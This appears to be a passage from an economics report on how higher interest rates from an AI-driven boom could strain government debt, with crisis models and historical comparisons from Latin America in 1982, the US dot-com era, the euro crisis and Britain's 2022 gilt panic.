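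Japan's exposure to higher rates is hard to judge from its gross debt alone. The government also owns bonds and loans, and the IMF puts its debt net of these at 134 percent of GDP, close to Italy's 129. If the interest on those assets rose as fast as the interest on the debt, the extra cost in year five would be about 1.1 percent of GDP instead of 1.7. But the Bank of Japan owns roughly half of the government's bonds, and it funded them with commercial banks' deposits, on which it pays a short-term rate. If short-term rates rose, the Japanese state as a whole would pay more on that part of its debt almost at once, whatever the maturity of the bonds. The same is true of Britain on a smaller scale.

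### Countries that borrow in dollars

Egypt's debt is smaller than that of any rich country in the table, but its extra interest is close to Italy's because it has to refinance more than a quarter of its debt every year. The table also leaves out currency risk. An AI boom that drew the world's savings to the United States would probably strengthen the dollar, which would increase the burden of Egypt's dollar debt in local currency.

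Kenya shows the size of the effect. The IMF expects its debt to be 71.6 percent of GDP this year and its overall deficit to be 6.4 percent. About half of the debt is in foreign currencies, mostly dollars. If those currencies rose by 25 percent against the shilling, Kenya's debt would grow by about 9 percent of GDP with no new borrowing. In the earlier example of a country with debt of 140 percent of GDP, the two-point rise in rates took between seven and eight years to add that much. Latin American governments faced both shocks at once in the 1980s.

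Dabla-Norris and Valdes find that many emerging economies can still borrow easily, at rates not far above those of rich countries, but they warn that investors' appetite for risk could change quickly. Low-income countries already spend more than 15 percent of their tax revenue on interest.

The rating agency Moody's expects AI to add an average of 1.5 percent a year to productivity across 106 countries (Bove 2026, *Before AI gains materialize*). That is the best available support for the view that the gains will spread widely, but the same average could also result if a few countries gained 4 percent and many gained almost nothing. The IMF estimates that AI affects 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide, so the share in poorer countries must be below 40 percent. These estimates, which Moody's cites, point to unequal gains, because poorer countries would have less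 disruption but also less growth.

Moody's also expects the costs to come first. A country that wants to take part may have to pay for power grids and data centres years before it collects any extra tax, and a state that already struggles to borrow has to choose between taking on more debt now and starting later. Qatar's sovereign fund has announced a $20 billion data-centre project, worth 9 percent of the country's GDP. Neither Egypt nor Kenya has a fund near that size, but they could afford better tax collection. According to Moody's, AI-powered digital systems could raise revenue by up to 1.3 percent of GDP in countries with weak enforcement, which would cover nearly all of the extra interest shown for Egypt in the table.

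## Judging when debt strain becomes a crisis

A strained budget becomes a crisis when lenders' fear of not being repaid raises the cost of the debt so much that default becomes a real risk. France could pay an extra 1.1 percent of GDP in interest every year and still sell every bond it offered. Its taxes or its debt ratio would be higher, but governments live with both for decades.

### Solvent at 3 percent, insolvent at 7

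Suppose a country has government debt of 100 percent of GDP, its economy grows by 2 percent a year in real terms, and it refinances a fifth of its debt each year. The largest primary surplus it can sustain, politically and economically, is 3 percent of GDP. The debt equation shows which real interest rates it can afford once it has refinanced all its debt.

| Real interest rate | Surplus that holds debt at 100% of GDP | Most debt that a 3% surplus can carry (% of GDP) |
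|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0 | 306 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 102 |
| 7% | 4.9 | 61 |

The state's largest surplus can stop its debt ratio from rising only if the real interest rate is no higher than about 5.1 percent. The state is comfortably solvent at 3 percent, but at 7 percent its debt ratio rises even with that surplus.

Lenders who want to earn 3 percent on average will ask for 7 if they see a 9 percent chance each year of a default that costs them 40 percent of their money. So this state can repay its lenders if they trust it and charge 3 percent, but if they doubt it and charge 7 percent, it eventually can't pay. Guillermo Calvo described this in 1988 with a model in which a government decides how much of its debt to honour after it sees the interest bill. It pays in full when the bill is small, because default is costly, but repudiates part of the debt when the bill is large.

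Such models allow both outcomes under the same budget, so an assessor can't use them to predict when lenders will change their minds. They are more useful for identifying states where a change of mind would matter. If this state owed 50 percent of GDP, it could pay 7 percent interest indefinitely, and the fear would have no basis.

### Lenders who refuse to renew

In Calvo's model, investors still lend to the state, but at a higher interest rate. Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe (2000) studied lenders who refuse to lend at all. In the example, bonds worth 20 percent of GDP fall due this year, and the state plans to repay them by selling new ones. Each lender should buy the new bonds if it expects the others to buy them, and refuse if it expects the others to refuse. Without the other lenders, the state would default on the new bonds too, because it can't raise 20 percent of GDP from taxes in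 a year.

A state with little debt falling due is safe from this kind of run. If it owed 60 percent of GDP in bonds spread evenly over twenty years, only 3 percent of GDP would fall due each year, and it could repay that from a surplus it can manage. Lenders who know this have no reason to run. A state with far too much debt defaults regardless of what lenders believe, so self-fulfilling runs threaten the states in between.

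### Spirals that take years

Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning (2019) modelled a slower kind of crisis, in which lenders keep lending at high rates and the debt grows until default becomes likely. Suppose lenders in the example start asking for 7 percent and never accept less.

| Year | Effective real rate (%) | Debt ratio, surplus stays at 1% of GDP | Highest rate the state could then bear (%) | Debt ratio, surplus rises to 3% at once |
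|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 101 | 5.0 | 99 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 104 | 4.9 | 98 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 109 | 4.8 | 99 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 129 | 4.4 | 105 |

This crisis is easy to ignore because little happens in the early years. But the fourth column, which shows the interest rate lenders would have to accept to rescue the state, falls throughout. It drops from 5 percent in year one to 4.4 percent by year ten.

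A government that raises its surplus immediately keeps its debt below 100 percent of GDP for six years. That doesn't solve the problem if the interest rate stays at 7 percent, but it gives lenders six years of evidence that the government will act. Lorenzoni and Werning found that the danger is smaller when debt is long-dated and when the government reliably tightens its budget as debt rises.

### The most a state can raise

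The largest attainable surplus matters a great deal in all of these cases, and it has both economic and political limits. The economic limit arises because higher taxes shrink the tax base. Suppose each extra point on the average tax rate shrinks the base by 0.8 percent of the size it would be with no taxes. A 40 percent rate then raises 27.2 percent of that no-tax size, a 50 percent rate raises 30 percent, and a 60 percent rate raises 31.2 percent, but a 70 percent rate raises only 30.8 percent.

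Huixin Bi (2012) used this reasoning to estimate fiscal limits, the most debt a state could service at its revenue-maximising tax rates. Nobody knows future growth, so the limit is a range, and lenders start to charge for risk before debt reaches it. The limit is very sensitive to growth. If lenders in the example expected 1 percent growth instead of 2 and still charged 3 percent, the state's limit would drop from 306 percent of GDP to about 150. If the interest rate also fell by a point, the limit would hardly change.

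The United States is far from the economic ceiling on revenue, since its federal government collects only 17.5 percent of GDP. The political ceiling is harder to estimate. To hold federal debt steady as a share of GDP with interest rates one percentage point above growth, Congress would have to turn a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP into a surplus of 1 percent. The tax base is large enough to cover that change several times over, but Congress has no recent record of attempting it.

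### Whose money the state owes

A government that borrows in its own central bank's currency need never run out of money to repay its bonds. If the central bank stands ready to buy them, lenders no longer have to worry about what other lenders will do, which removes the reason for the run that Cole and Kehoe describe. Sometimes the promise to buy bonds is enough, and the central bank buys few or none.

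This protection doesn't cover inflation, which Calvo's paper also treated as a way of repudiating debt. Suppose lenders to the example state expect 6 percent inflation because they think the government will eventually need it. They ask for a nominal rate of about 9 percent, to earn 3 percent after inflation. If the central bank then keeps inflation at 2 percent, the real rate is about 7 percent and the state is insolvent, so it must either default or allow the inflation that lenders expected.

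Such a state has three ways to avoid default, each with a cost:

- **Central-bank purchases.** As in Japan, the state as a whole swaps long debt for overnight debt. If the central bank buys bonds worth 30 percent of GDP, a two-point rise in short-term rates costs 0.6 percent of GDP in the first year, instead of about 0.1.
- **Capped yields.** The central bank promises to buy as many bonds as it takes to hold yields below some level. The US Federal Reserve capped long-term yields at 2.5 percent from 1942 to 1951. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, reports that inflation reached 14 percent in 1947, so a saver earning 2.5 percent lost about a tenth of their purchasing power that year. Bondholders lost roughly a third of their real wealth before the cap ended.
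- **Inflation.** Prices rise faster than lenders allowed for, and old debt shrinks relative to GDP. With debt of 100 percent of GDP, five years of inflation five points above expectations would erode about 13 points if the government refinances a fifth each year, but only about 5 if it refinances half. Inflation does nothing to debt in foreign currency or debt linked to prices.

Hanno Lustig, a finance professor at Stanford, adds that capped yields amount to a hidden tax, which falls mainly on poorer and younger savers because they keep their money in bank deposits. Easy money may not help the economy either. In a study of many countries since 2010, the BIS found that after lenders lowered their assessment of a government's finances, output and prices were hit harder where the central bank let its real rate turn negative than where it resisted inflation.

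Foreign-currency borrowers have none of these options, and a falling currency speeds up the run. Each fall raises the debt in local-currency terms, as in the Kenyan example, and gives investors another reason to sell. The central bank can defend the currency only until its dollar reserves run out. Borrowing in local currency helps, but foreigners who hold the bonds can still sell them all at once, as the BIS warns.

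Italy and France are in between. The European Central Bank can stop a run on their bonds, but neither government can order it to, and for much of 2010 to 2012 lenders doubted that it would.

### Funds that hold bonds with borrowed money

Lenders' willingness to hold government debt also depends on how much money they can borrow themselves. In the BIS's model, a state reaches its debt limit where its largest surplus just covers the interest cost:

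largest surplus = (r − g − y) × debt + a × debt²

Here r is the interest rate before any effect of market conditions, y is how much calm, well-funded markets lower that rate, and a measures how steeply the rate climbs as the state borrows more. Debt is measured as a multiple of GDP. If r − g − y is 0.5 percent, a is 1 percent and the largest surplus is 3 percent of GDP, the debt limit is 150 percent of GDP. If a market panic then raises r − g − y to 1 percent and a to 2 percent, the limit drops to 100 percent of GDP, even though the government's budget hasn't changed.

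Hedge funds have made such panics more likely in the United States. They profit from a small gap between the price of a Treasury bond and the price of a futures contract, which is an agreement to sell that bond later at a price fixed today. The trade goes wrong in steps:

1. A fund buys $100 million of bonds and sells futures on them, which cost slightly more than the bonds.
2. It borrows the $100 million overnight, with the bonds as security, and renews the loan every day. Its own money at stake is the deposit on the futures, say $2 million.
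3. Yields jump. The bonds lose value and the futures position gains about as much, so the fund should be safe.
4. In a disorderly market, though, the bonds fall by 1 percent more than the futures. The fund has lost half its money, and the futures exchange wants a larger deposit because prices are swinging.
5. The fund sells its bonds. Other funds hold the same position and do the same, so yields rise further.

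About 70 percent of hedge funds' dollar loans in this market require no safety margin, according to the BIS, so those loans can cover the full value of the bonds. Lustig puts hedge funds' net short position in Treasury futures, the usual measure of this trade, at $1.15 trillion at the end of 2025, up from about $0.5 trillion in early 2020. In March 2020 the ten-year yield rose by 0.68 points in eight trading days, and the Federal Reserve bought $1.6 trillion of Treasuries to restore order. British pension funds with leveraged bond holdings set off a similar spiral in 2022.

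A sale like this is not a fiscal crisis by itself, because a government refinances very little of its debt in a single week and a central bank can end the selling in days. The danger is that lenders take the jump in yields as a sign that the budget is unsustainable and stay away after the selling ends.

### The buybacks of August 2026

The US Treasury tried to calm the bond market this summer. On 18 August the thirty-year yield reached 5.34 percent, then its highest since 2007. In a routine buyback that day, holders offered the Treasury nearly $20 billion of long bonds, and it bought $2 billion. The next day it at least doubled the size of its buybacks of bonds with ten to thirty years left to run, as Psaledakis, Lawder and Burns (2026) reported in *US Treasury to double sizes of some debt buyback operations*. The thirty-year yield fell as low as 5.19 percent.

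Most of that relief was gone by the end of the week. Brooks saw the buybacks as an attempt to cap yields, and reports that the dollar fell sharply as investors bought other safe assets, fearing that the government would pay its debts with new money. On 9 September the Treasury raised the next buyback to $6 billion, and the ten-year yield climbed above 4.85 percent that day (Revell, *Treasury to buy back up to $6B in longer-term debt*, 2026). By 29 September the thirty-year yield was above 5.61 percent. Michael Cloherty, a strategist at CIBC Capital Markets, said that large bargain-hunting buyers had been absent for more than a month (The Straits Times, *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002*, 2026).

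The buybacks were too small to cap yields for long. The asset manager NISA calculated that the change would lift long-dated purchases from $64 billion a year to at least $128 billion, while the Treasury sells $444 billion of twenty- and thirty-year bonds a year. The buybacks look larger relative to AI companies' bond sales. Continuum Economics' *Bessent's Buybacks* crudely estimates that they would remove about a third of the long-term risk those companies were expected to add to the market in 2026.

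Treasury buybacks also differ from central-bank purchases because the Treasury can't create money. Reuters' *US Treasury to stick to debt auction schedule despite bigger buybacks* (2026) explains that it has to pay from its cash balance, about $940 billion at the time, or sell short-term debt. The second option reduces the supply of long bonds and increases the amount the Treasury must refinance soon. Treasury bills, which fall due within a year, already stood at $6.99 trillion, or about 22 percent of GDP. Investors who feared money creation were therefore worried about what might happen later, not about the buybacks themselves. Money creation would require the Federal Reserve to cooperate, and Calhoun (2026), in *The hawk Fed Chair who broke the bond market?*, describes Kevin Warsh as perhaps its most hawkish chair since Paul Volcker.

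### A warning or a blockage

Lustig argues that officials should interfere with bond prices as little as possible. In his account, investors have stopped treating Treasuries as perfectly safe, but the Federal Reserve still uses models in which future taxes cover whatever the government borrows. When bad budget news pushes yields up, officials who believe those models blame a malfunction in the dealers, loans and funds through which bonds are traded. They buy bonds and yields fall, which removes the one signal that might have made Congress act.

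His best evidence comes from days when investors learned that deficits would be larger. Yields barely moved on such days in the 2010s, but since 2020 they have clearly risen. Expected inflation and the term premium account for much of the rise, and the price of insurance against a US default doesn't respond. One would expect this of a state that borrows in its own currency. Investors also used to accept lower yields on ten-year Treasuries than on comparable foreign government bonds, but from 2017 to 2025 they required 0.22 percentage points more on average, after allowing for currency risk.

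Those who emphasize market functioning have a reasonable reply. PIMCO, in a note carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), thinks buybacks can help the market function and lower the government's borrowing costs on average, but can't change the fundamentals. Bessent cited thin August trading and competition from corporate bonds as his reasons for increasing buybacks. The BIS finds that the same budget surprise moves yields more when a market is illiquid, so part of any jump in such a market reflects illiquidity rather than the budget. The BIS wants central banks to remain able to step in with temporary purchases that are easy to reverse.

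Lustig agrees with the other side that the market malfunctioned in March 2020 and that the Federal Reserve had to act. He also doubts that anyone can tell a budget shock from a market failure while it is happening. The two sides disagree about how often officials should treat an unclear case as a market failure and intervene.

August's events fit the plumbing view poorly. Under the Treasury's published guidance, buybacks are not meant for acute market stress, as FXStreet (2026) pointed out, and holders had offered fewer bonds on 18 August than in any other operation of that type this year. If a blockage had been the main problem, a larger buyer should have brought lasting relief. But the rise in yields that followed doesn't prove Lustig right either. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* in November attributed the rise in rates since August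 to stronger economic activity and the borrowing that goes with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase. The purchases were also too small to hide anything from Congress. Lustig's concern applies much better to the $4.9 trillion that the Federal Reserve added to its balance sheet between March 2020 and March 2022, by CME Group's figures.

### Good and bad news about AI

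Expected growth from AI could stop a run. In the example, fearful lenders demand 7 percent interest, but the state can sustain only 5.1 percent. If lenders came to expect growth of 4 percent instead of 2 percent, the state could sustain 7.1 percent, and their fear would no longer be justified.

The safe rate would probably rise too, though. If it rises by half a point for each extra point of growth, in line with the cross-country estimates of Chow and colleagues, fearful lenders ask for 8 percent and the state still fails. Growth would have to rise by nearly four points for the state to be safe. If the safe rate rises one for one with growth, extra growth hardly helps without a bigger surplus. With 4 percent growth and a safe rate of 5 percent, fearful lenders ask for 9 percent, which the state can bear if it can run a surplus of 5 percent of GDP. So good news about AI calms lenders mainly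 when they believe the government will use the proceeds to run a bigger surplus.

Disappointing growth is more dangerous when a government has already spent the expected gains. Suppose lenders expect 4 percent growth, the government cuts taxes, and the debt ratio climbs to 120 percent. If AI then disappoints and growth forecasts return to 2 percent, the highest interest rate the state can bear falls from 6.6 percent to about 4.5 percent, half a percentage point lower than if nobody had forecast a boom. The state also keeps paying boom-time rates on the long bonds it sold, so long maturities, which protect it when rates rise, slow its recovery in this case.

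If AI disappointed, capital gains tax revenue would fall with share prices, and the government might have to rescue lenders to AI companies at the same time. The BIS notes that investors can mark down the price of a government's debt after a growth downgrade, even if the government has not raised spending or cut taxes.

A bust would hurt some countries more than others. When investors became worried about AI companies' debts in October, they bought Treasuries and American yields fell. In a larger bust, the United States might again borrow more cheaply while investors pulled money out of Egypt or Kenya. Lustig's evidence suggests that short-term Treasuries are now a more dependable refuge than long-term ones, whose prices fell along with shares in April 2025.

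### Warning signs

The interest-growth gap is a good guide to where debt is heading, but it gives little warning of a crisis. The BIS finds that debt crises have often begun while the gap was low or negative, and that the gap tends to widen only shortly beforehand. Most of the better warning signs concern refinancing and lenders' behaviour.

| Sign | What it indicates | United States |
|---|---|---|
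| Debt due within a year (% of GDP) | How much lenders could refuse to renew | About 22 for bills alone |
| Bills as a share of debt held outside the central bank | How fast higher rates reach the budget | 25% in April 2026; the Treasury's advisers have favoured 15–20% |
| Foreign-currency debt | Whether a falling currency adds to debt | None of significance |
| Currency falls when officials buy bonds | Lenders expect inflation | Happened in August, according to Brooks |
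| Yields jump on budget news | Lenders doubt that taxes will cover the debt | Clearly since 2020 |
| Government yields rise while those of top-rated companies fall | Lenders doubt the state in particular | Treasuries have lost nearly all their safety advantage over such companies since 2022 |
| Hedge funds' borrowed positions | Risk of a disorderly sale | $1.15 trillion at the end of 2025 |
| AI growth built into budget plans | Damage from a disappointment | Very little: 0.1 points a year |

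One sign of debt strain means little without its recent history. On 17 November the Treasury offered to buy back $6 billion of long bonds and bought only $1.18 billion, which is more likely a sign of calm than of strain, because holders wanted to sell less than in recent operations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Buys $1.18 Billion in Long-Term Bonds* (2026) reports that they offered only $4.5 billion, after at least $10.5 billion in each of the previous seven operations.

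Which signs to check first depends on the currency a government borrows in. For Egypt or Kenya, an assessor should first compare the foreign-currency debt due within a year with the central bank's reserves, because a run there can end in default within months. For the United States, Britain or Japan, the exchange rate and long-term inflation expectations deserve the most attention, because lenders to those governments have much more reason to fear being repaid in money that has lost value than to fear default.

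## Comparing with past interest-rate shocks

Governments have faced sharp rises in real interest rates many times, and four cases from the past half-century are the most useful comparisons. Latin American states owed dollar debts at floating rates when American rates soared after 1979. The United States had high real rates during a technology boom in the late 1990s. Between 2010 and 2012, Greece and Italy owed debts in a currency that neither could create. In 2022, Britain owed long-dated debt in its own currency, but some of the largest holders had borrowed to buy it.

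| Episode | Real interest rate (%) | Debt (% of GDP) | Real growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America, 1979–82 | −1 to 2 in 1975–80; 6 in 1981–82 | Under 30 (external debt) | 5.5 in 1950–80; about 1 in the 1980s |
| United States, 1993–2000 | About 0 in 1993; almost 4 in 1998 | 48 in 1993; 34 in 2000 | About 4.3 in 1996–2000 |
| Greece, 2009–12 | About 3 in 2009; over 30 in early 2012 | 127 in 2009; over 170 in 2011 | About −7 in 2010–12 |
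| Italy, 2010–12 | About 2 in 2010; about 5 in late 2011 | 119 in 2010; 126 in 2012 | Under 1 in 2011; about −3 in 2012 |
| Britain, 2022 | About −2 in January; above 1 by October | About 100 | Over 4 in 2022; under 1 in 2023 |

The rates are comparable only within a row. The Latin American figures are the cost of bank loans adjusted for American inflation, and the American ones are the central bank's rate adjusted for inflation. The Greek and Italian figures are ten-year yields minus about two points of expected inflation, and the British ones are yields on thirty-year inflation-linked bonds.

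Latin America had the lowest debt in the table and one of the worst outcomes, because of the kind of debt it had.

### Latin America from 1979

In the 1970s, oil exporters deposited their earnings with large American banks, which lent the money on to Latin America. The region's outstanding debt grew from $29 billion in 1970 to $159 billion in 1978 and $327 billion in 1982 (Sims and Romero, *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*). Much of it carried a floating rate, which the banks reset every three or six months at a small margin over LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to each other in London. Bértola and Ocampo (2012), in *Latin America's debt crisis and "lost decade"*, estimate that the real rate on the region's debt was only between −1 and 2 percent from 1975 to 1980.

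In late 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, began to raise rates steeply to stop inflation. *Capital Flow Cycles* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2017) reports that the real US policy rate rose by 9.5 percentage points between 1975 and 1982. Interest payments on floating-rate loans rose within months. If a state owed 30 percent of GDP in such loans, a six-point rise would cost it 1.8 percent of GDP in the first year. The same rise would cost a state only 1.2 percent of GDP in the first year if it owed 140 percent of GDP in bonds and refinanced a seventh of them each year.

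The debtors also had to pay in dollars, and they were earning fewer of them because the rich countries went into recession and the prices of raw materials fell. Bértola and Ocampo stress that both the high rates and the low commodity prices lasted for nearly a quarter of a century, which would have been hard to foresee in 1980.

The rate rise produced a crisis in just under three years. In August 1982 Mexico's finance minister told American officials and the IMF that his country could no longer service its $80 billion debt. According to the IMF's official history, Mexico's failure alerted the world to a possible systemic collapse, though Mexico was neither the first indebted economy to fail nor the largest. Sixteen Latin American countries and eleven poorer countries elsewhere eventually rescheduled their debts.

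The crisis took much longer to resolve than to build up. The nine largest American lending banks held Latin American debt worth 176 percent of their capital. Fully recognizing the losses might have shown them to be insolvent, so regulators let them delay doing so. Official lenders lent the debtors enough to pay interest but not principal, in return for promises to close their budget deficits. In 1989 the US Treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, accepted that the loans would never be repaid in full and proposed permanent reductions. Private lenders had forgiven $61 billion by 1994, about a third of what was outstanding. By then the region had lost a decade of growth, and its income per person had fallen from 112 to 98 percent of the world average.

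Higher interest costs alone may not explain the defaults. Almeida, Esquivel and colleagues (2026), in *Default and Interest Rate Shocks*, built a model of a government that can default and later bargain with its lenders, and fitted it to Mexico before 1982. They then hit it with a rate rise the size of Volcker's and counted how often the government defaulted:

| What happens to defaulted debt | Rate rises that trigger default, wait of over five years to renegotiate | Wait of two years |
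|---|---|---|
| Lenders lose everything | 5% | 7% |
| Lenders recover a fixed share | 12% | 25% |
| Lenders and government bargain over the share | 21% | 41% |

High real interest rates make lenders willing to accept less in a debt restructuring, because they value future repayment less. Suppose a bank expects to recover 60 cents on the dollar in five years. That is worth 54 cents today at a real rate of 2 percent and 41 cents at 8 percent, so the bank would refuse an offer of 45 cents now in the first case and accept it in the second. High world rates therefore make default more attractive to a government, even before it counts the interest it saves.

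Almeida and colleagues found that, in 17 debt restructurings between 1999 and 2020, lenders lost 6 to 7 percentage points more for each percentage point increase in the US real rate. The evidence for this link is thin because it relies on cases such as Ecuador, whose lenders lost 65 percent in June 2009, and Antigua and Barbuda, whose lenders lost nothing that December. Yields on one-year Treasuries hardly changed between those months. The measured real rate fell because US inflation rose from below zero to almost 3 percent, and it is hard to believe that lenders were bargaining over that change.

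Even so, the table is useful for judging an AI shock. In every version of the model, the government is more likely to repay its debts than default after a rate rise as sharp as Volcker's. The default risk reaches 41 percent only if the government expects a quick settlement.

A poor country that gets higher rates from an American AI boom without any of the growth would be in much the same position as Mexico in 1980, particularly if it has short-term or floating-rate dollar debt. The main difference is that Volcker's rates caused an American recession that cut demand for Latin American exports, while an AI boom would probably raise American spending, and building data centres and power lines would raise demand for copper. A copper exporter would therefore be better off than in 1982, but an oil importer that relies on call centres might not be.

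### The United States in the late 1990s

The benign case began when the Federal Reserve doubled its policy rate from 3 to 6 percent in the year to February 1995. During the same tightening, the ten-year yield rose from a little over 5 percent to about 8 percent. Real rates then stayed high as inflation fell. Reinhart and colleagues put the rise in the real policy rate at 3.7 percentage points between 1993 and 1998. The Treasury's first ten-year inflation-linked bonds, sold in January 1997, yielded about 3.4 percent. By January 2000 new ones yielded about 4.3 percent, well above the 2.93 percent yield on 3 December 2026. Part of that high yield compensated investors for holding a new and thinly traded bond.

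Productivity was rising quickly as firms learned to use computers and networks. Output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and then almost twice as fast. GDP grew by more than 4 percent a year from 1997 to 2000. The federal government went from a deficit of 3.8 percent of GDP in 1993 to a surplus of 2.3 percent in 2000, the third of four surpluses in a row.

By the debt equation, primary surpluses account for the whole fall in the country's debt ratio from 1994 to 2000. The surpluses added up to about 17 percent of GDP, while the debt ratio fell by 14 points. Growth did no more than keep up with interest, as the household formula predicts when θ is about 1. In the studies of AI by Dynan and colleagues, the gain also comes through the primary balance.

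The boom produced part of that improvement in the primary balance. Revenue rose to 20 percent of GDP in 2000, helped by taxes on capital gains and on high earners' pay. But Congress had also raised taxes in 1990 and 1993 and capped the spending it sets each year, and the end of the Cold War let defence spending fall from nearly 5 percent of GDP in 1992 to about 3 percent in 2000. An AI boom would not bring a similar fall in defence spending if it set off the arms race that Harris and his co-authors expect.

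Congress then spent the gains before they arrived. In January 2001 CBO projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the following ten years. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chair, told Congress that month that surpluses this large would pay off the debt and leave the government buying private assets, which he saw as a reason to cut taxes. Congress cut taxes by an estimated $1.35 trillion over ten years in June 2001, and by another $350 billion in 2003.

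By then the Nasdaq, the technology share index, had lost more than three-quarters of its value, and the capital gains had disappeared too. The budget was back in deficit in 2002. The tax cuts, the 2001 recession and the share crash reduced revenue to under 16 percent of GDP by 2004, while two wars and a new drug benefit for older people added to spending. Over the ten years CBO had forecast, the government ran deficits of about $6 trillion. CBO later attributed over a quarter of the difference between its forecast and the outcome to errors about the economy and tax receipts, and the rest to laws Congress had passed.

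Productivity grew by about 3 percent a year or more from 2001 to 2004, faster than during the dot-com boom. AI could likewise deliver everything its makers promise while the tax revenue that depends on AI companies' share prices disappears.

No fiscal crisis followed, because federal debt was only about a third of GDP when the surpluses ended and lenders had little reason to worry. If the same sequence (a boom, a projection of large surpluses, a permanent tax cut, a crash) happened today, it would start from three times as much debt relative to GDP. Of the four episodes, this one most resembles an AI boom that goes well, and it mainly shows how Congress's decisions during a boom affect later debt.

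### Greece and Italy, 2010 to 2012

In the euro crisis, borrowing costs rose because lenders wanted a higher return for the risk that a government would default, or leave the euro and repay in a weaker currency, not because world real rates rose. German ten-year yields fell from over 3 percent in early 2011 to under 1.5 percent in mid-2012, while Italian yields rose sharply.

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12 percent of GDP, more than three times the previous official figure. It was later revised to about 15 percent. Seven months after the announcement, Greece had lost its lenders and needed a €110 billion rescue from other euro states and the IMF. Private lenders, many of them French, German and Greek banks, carried most of the risk. In March 2012 they swapped about €200 billion of bonds for new ones with a face value 53.5 percent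 lower, in the largest government debt restructuring in history. Official lenders still had to supply a second rescue.

Greece's debt ratio rose despite severe austerity because GDP collapsed. A government that owes 127 percent of GDP and pays a real interest rate of 3 percent will owe about 141 percent after a year in which the economy shrinks by 7 percent, even with a balanced primary budget. Greece started with a primary deficit of about 10 percent of GDP. No plausible interest rate would have made its debt sustainable without a large write-off or years of transfers.

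In 2009 Italy owed nearly as much as Greece relative to GDP, but it had a primary surplus, and most of its bonds had years to run. Its interest payments rose only from about 4.3 percent of GDP in 2010 to 5.2 percent in 2012. The problem was lenders' expectations. In November 2011 the ten-year yield passed 7 percent, a real rate of about 5 percent. If that rate had lasted until Italy refinanced all its debt, and the economy had not grown, the government would have needed a primary surplus of about 6 percent of GDP to keep its debt stable relative to GDP. At a real rate of 2.5 percent it would have needed 3 percent, and it already had a little over 2. Italy was close to the state described earlier, in which a government is solvent at one interest rate and insolvent at another.

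The European Central Bank (ECB) first bought bonds in limited amounts. From August 2011 it bought about €100 billion of Italian debt, but Italian yields still went above 7 percent three months after it started. On 26 July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the bank offered unlimited purchases of short-dated bonds from states that accepted a reform programme. It never bought any bonds under that scheme, yet the Italian ten-year yield fell from about 6.5 percent before the speech to about 4.5 percent by the end of the year. Other things helped, including an agreement on banking supervision, but the promise worked after €100 billion of purchases had failed, which is good evidence that investors were afraid of other lenders leaving. The US Treasury's limited buybacks of August 2026 look more like the ECB's first attempt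 than its second.

An AI shock would test Italy differently from the 2011 crisis, because the ECB could prevent only the part of a rise in yields caused by panic, not the part caused by a higher world rate. That would still help a great deal, since panic added several percentage points to Italy's ten-year yield in 2011. But the ECB's current scheme for doing this, created in 2022, covers only disorderly moves in yields that a country's own fundamentals don't justify, so officials would have to decide quickly how much of a rise came from panic.

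### Britain in September 2022

Central banks around the world were already raising rates when Britain's crisis began in September 2022. British inflation was about 10 percent, the Bank of England had been tightening since December 2021, and the yield on thirty-year inflation-linked bonds had climbed from about −2 percent. On 23 September the new government announced £45 billion a year of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them or publishing the usual independent forecast. Yields on ordinary thirty-year bonds rose by well over a percentage point in a few days and briefly passed 5 percent.

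Long-dated bonds protected the government, since a one-point rise in yields would have added less than 0.1 percent of GDP to its interest bill in the first year. Pension funds were more exposed. They owe payments decades ahead, and the present value of those payments falls when yields rise and vice versa. To match these changes, many funds borrowed to hold more long government bonds than they could have bought with their own money.

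Suppose a pension fund put in £25 million and borrowed £75 million to hold £100 million of thirty-year bonds. A one-point rise in yields cuts the price of such bonds by roughly a fifth, so the fund loses about £20 million and its lenders immediately ask for more security. On paper the fund is no worse off, because the value of the pensions it owes has also fallen. But that fall doesn't give it cash to meet the lenders' demands. In September 2022, funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed yields up and led to more demands for cash.

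On 28 September, five days after the announcement, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long bonds a day. Thirty-year yields fell by about a percentage point that afternoon. The Bank bought a total of £19.3 billion, much less than the £65 billion it had offered to buy. It stopped on 14 October as planned and had sold the bonds by mid-January. The government reversed most of the tax cuts on 17 October, and the prime minister announced her resignation on 20 October.

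Britain's 2022 episode was a market panic that forced an emergency reversal of the budget, not a full fiscal crisis, because the government could always borrow at rates it could pay. The damage came from how fast yields rose. In 2025, British thirty-year yields rose above their 2022 peak, but over months instead of days, and pension funds, which by then kept larger cash buffers, coped.

For AI, this is the most worrying of the four in one respect, because lenders' beliefs about transformative AI can change in a week. If a convincing demonstration raised long-term real yields by a percentage point in days, it would first hurt investors who held long-term bonds with borrowed money, which in the United States today means hedge funds. The British case also had an easy remedy, since the Treasury could withdraw the policy that had frightened investors, but a finance minister could not withdraw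 a technological breakthrough.

### Evidence from many crises

Single episodes can't show how often rising rates lead to trouble. Reinhart and colleagues compiled data on external debt defaults in more than 120 countries since 1800, and on cross-border lending. They count 14 worldwide booms in this lending, 11 of which ended with a sharp increase in defaults. All six major spikes in new defaults came after a boom had ended. In four of those six, commodity prices collapsed and interest rates rose in the financial centres at about the same time, as in the early 1980s.

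They estimate that a country's risk of starting a default rises by 12 percentage points over the five years after a boom ends. The average risk is 2 percent a year, or about 10 percent over five years, so the end of a boom roughly doubles it. But the end of a boom explains less than 1 percent of the variation in which countries default and when, because most defaults have local causes.

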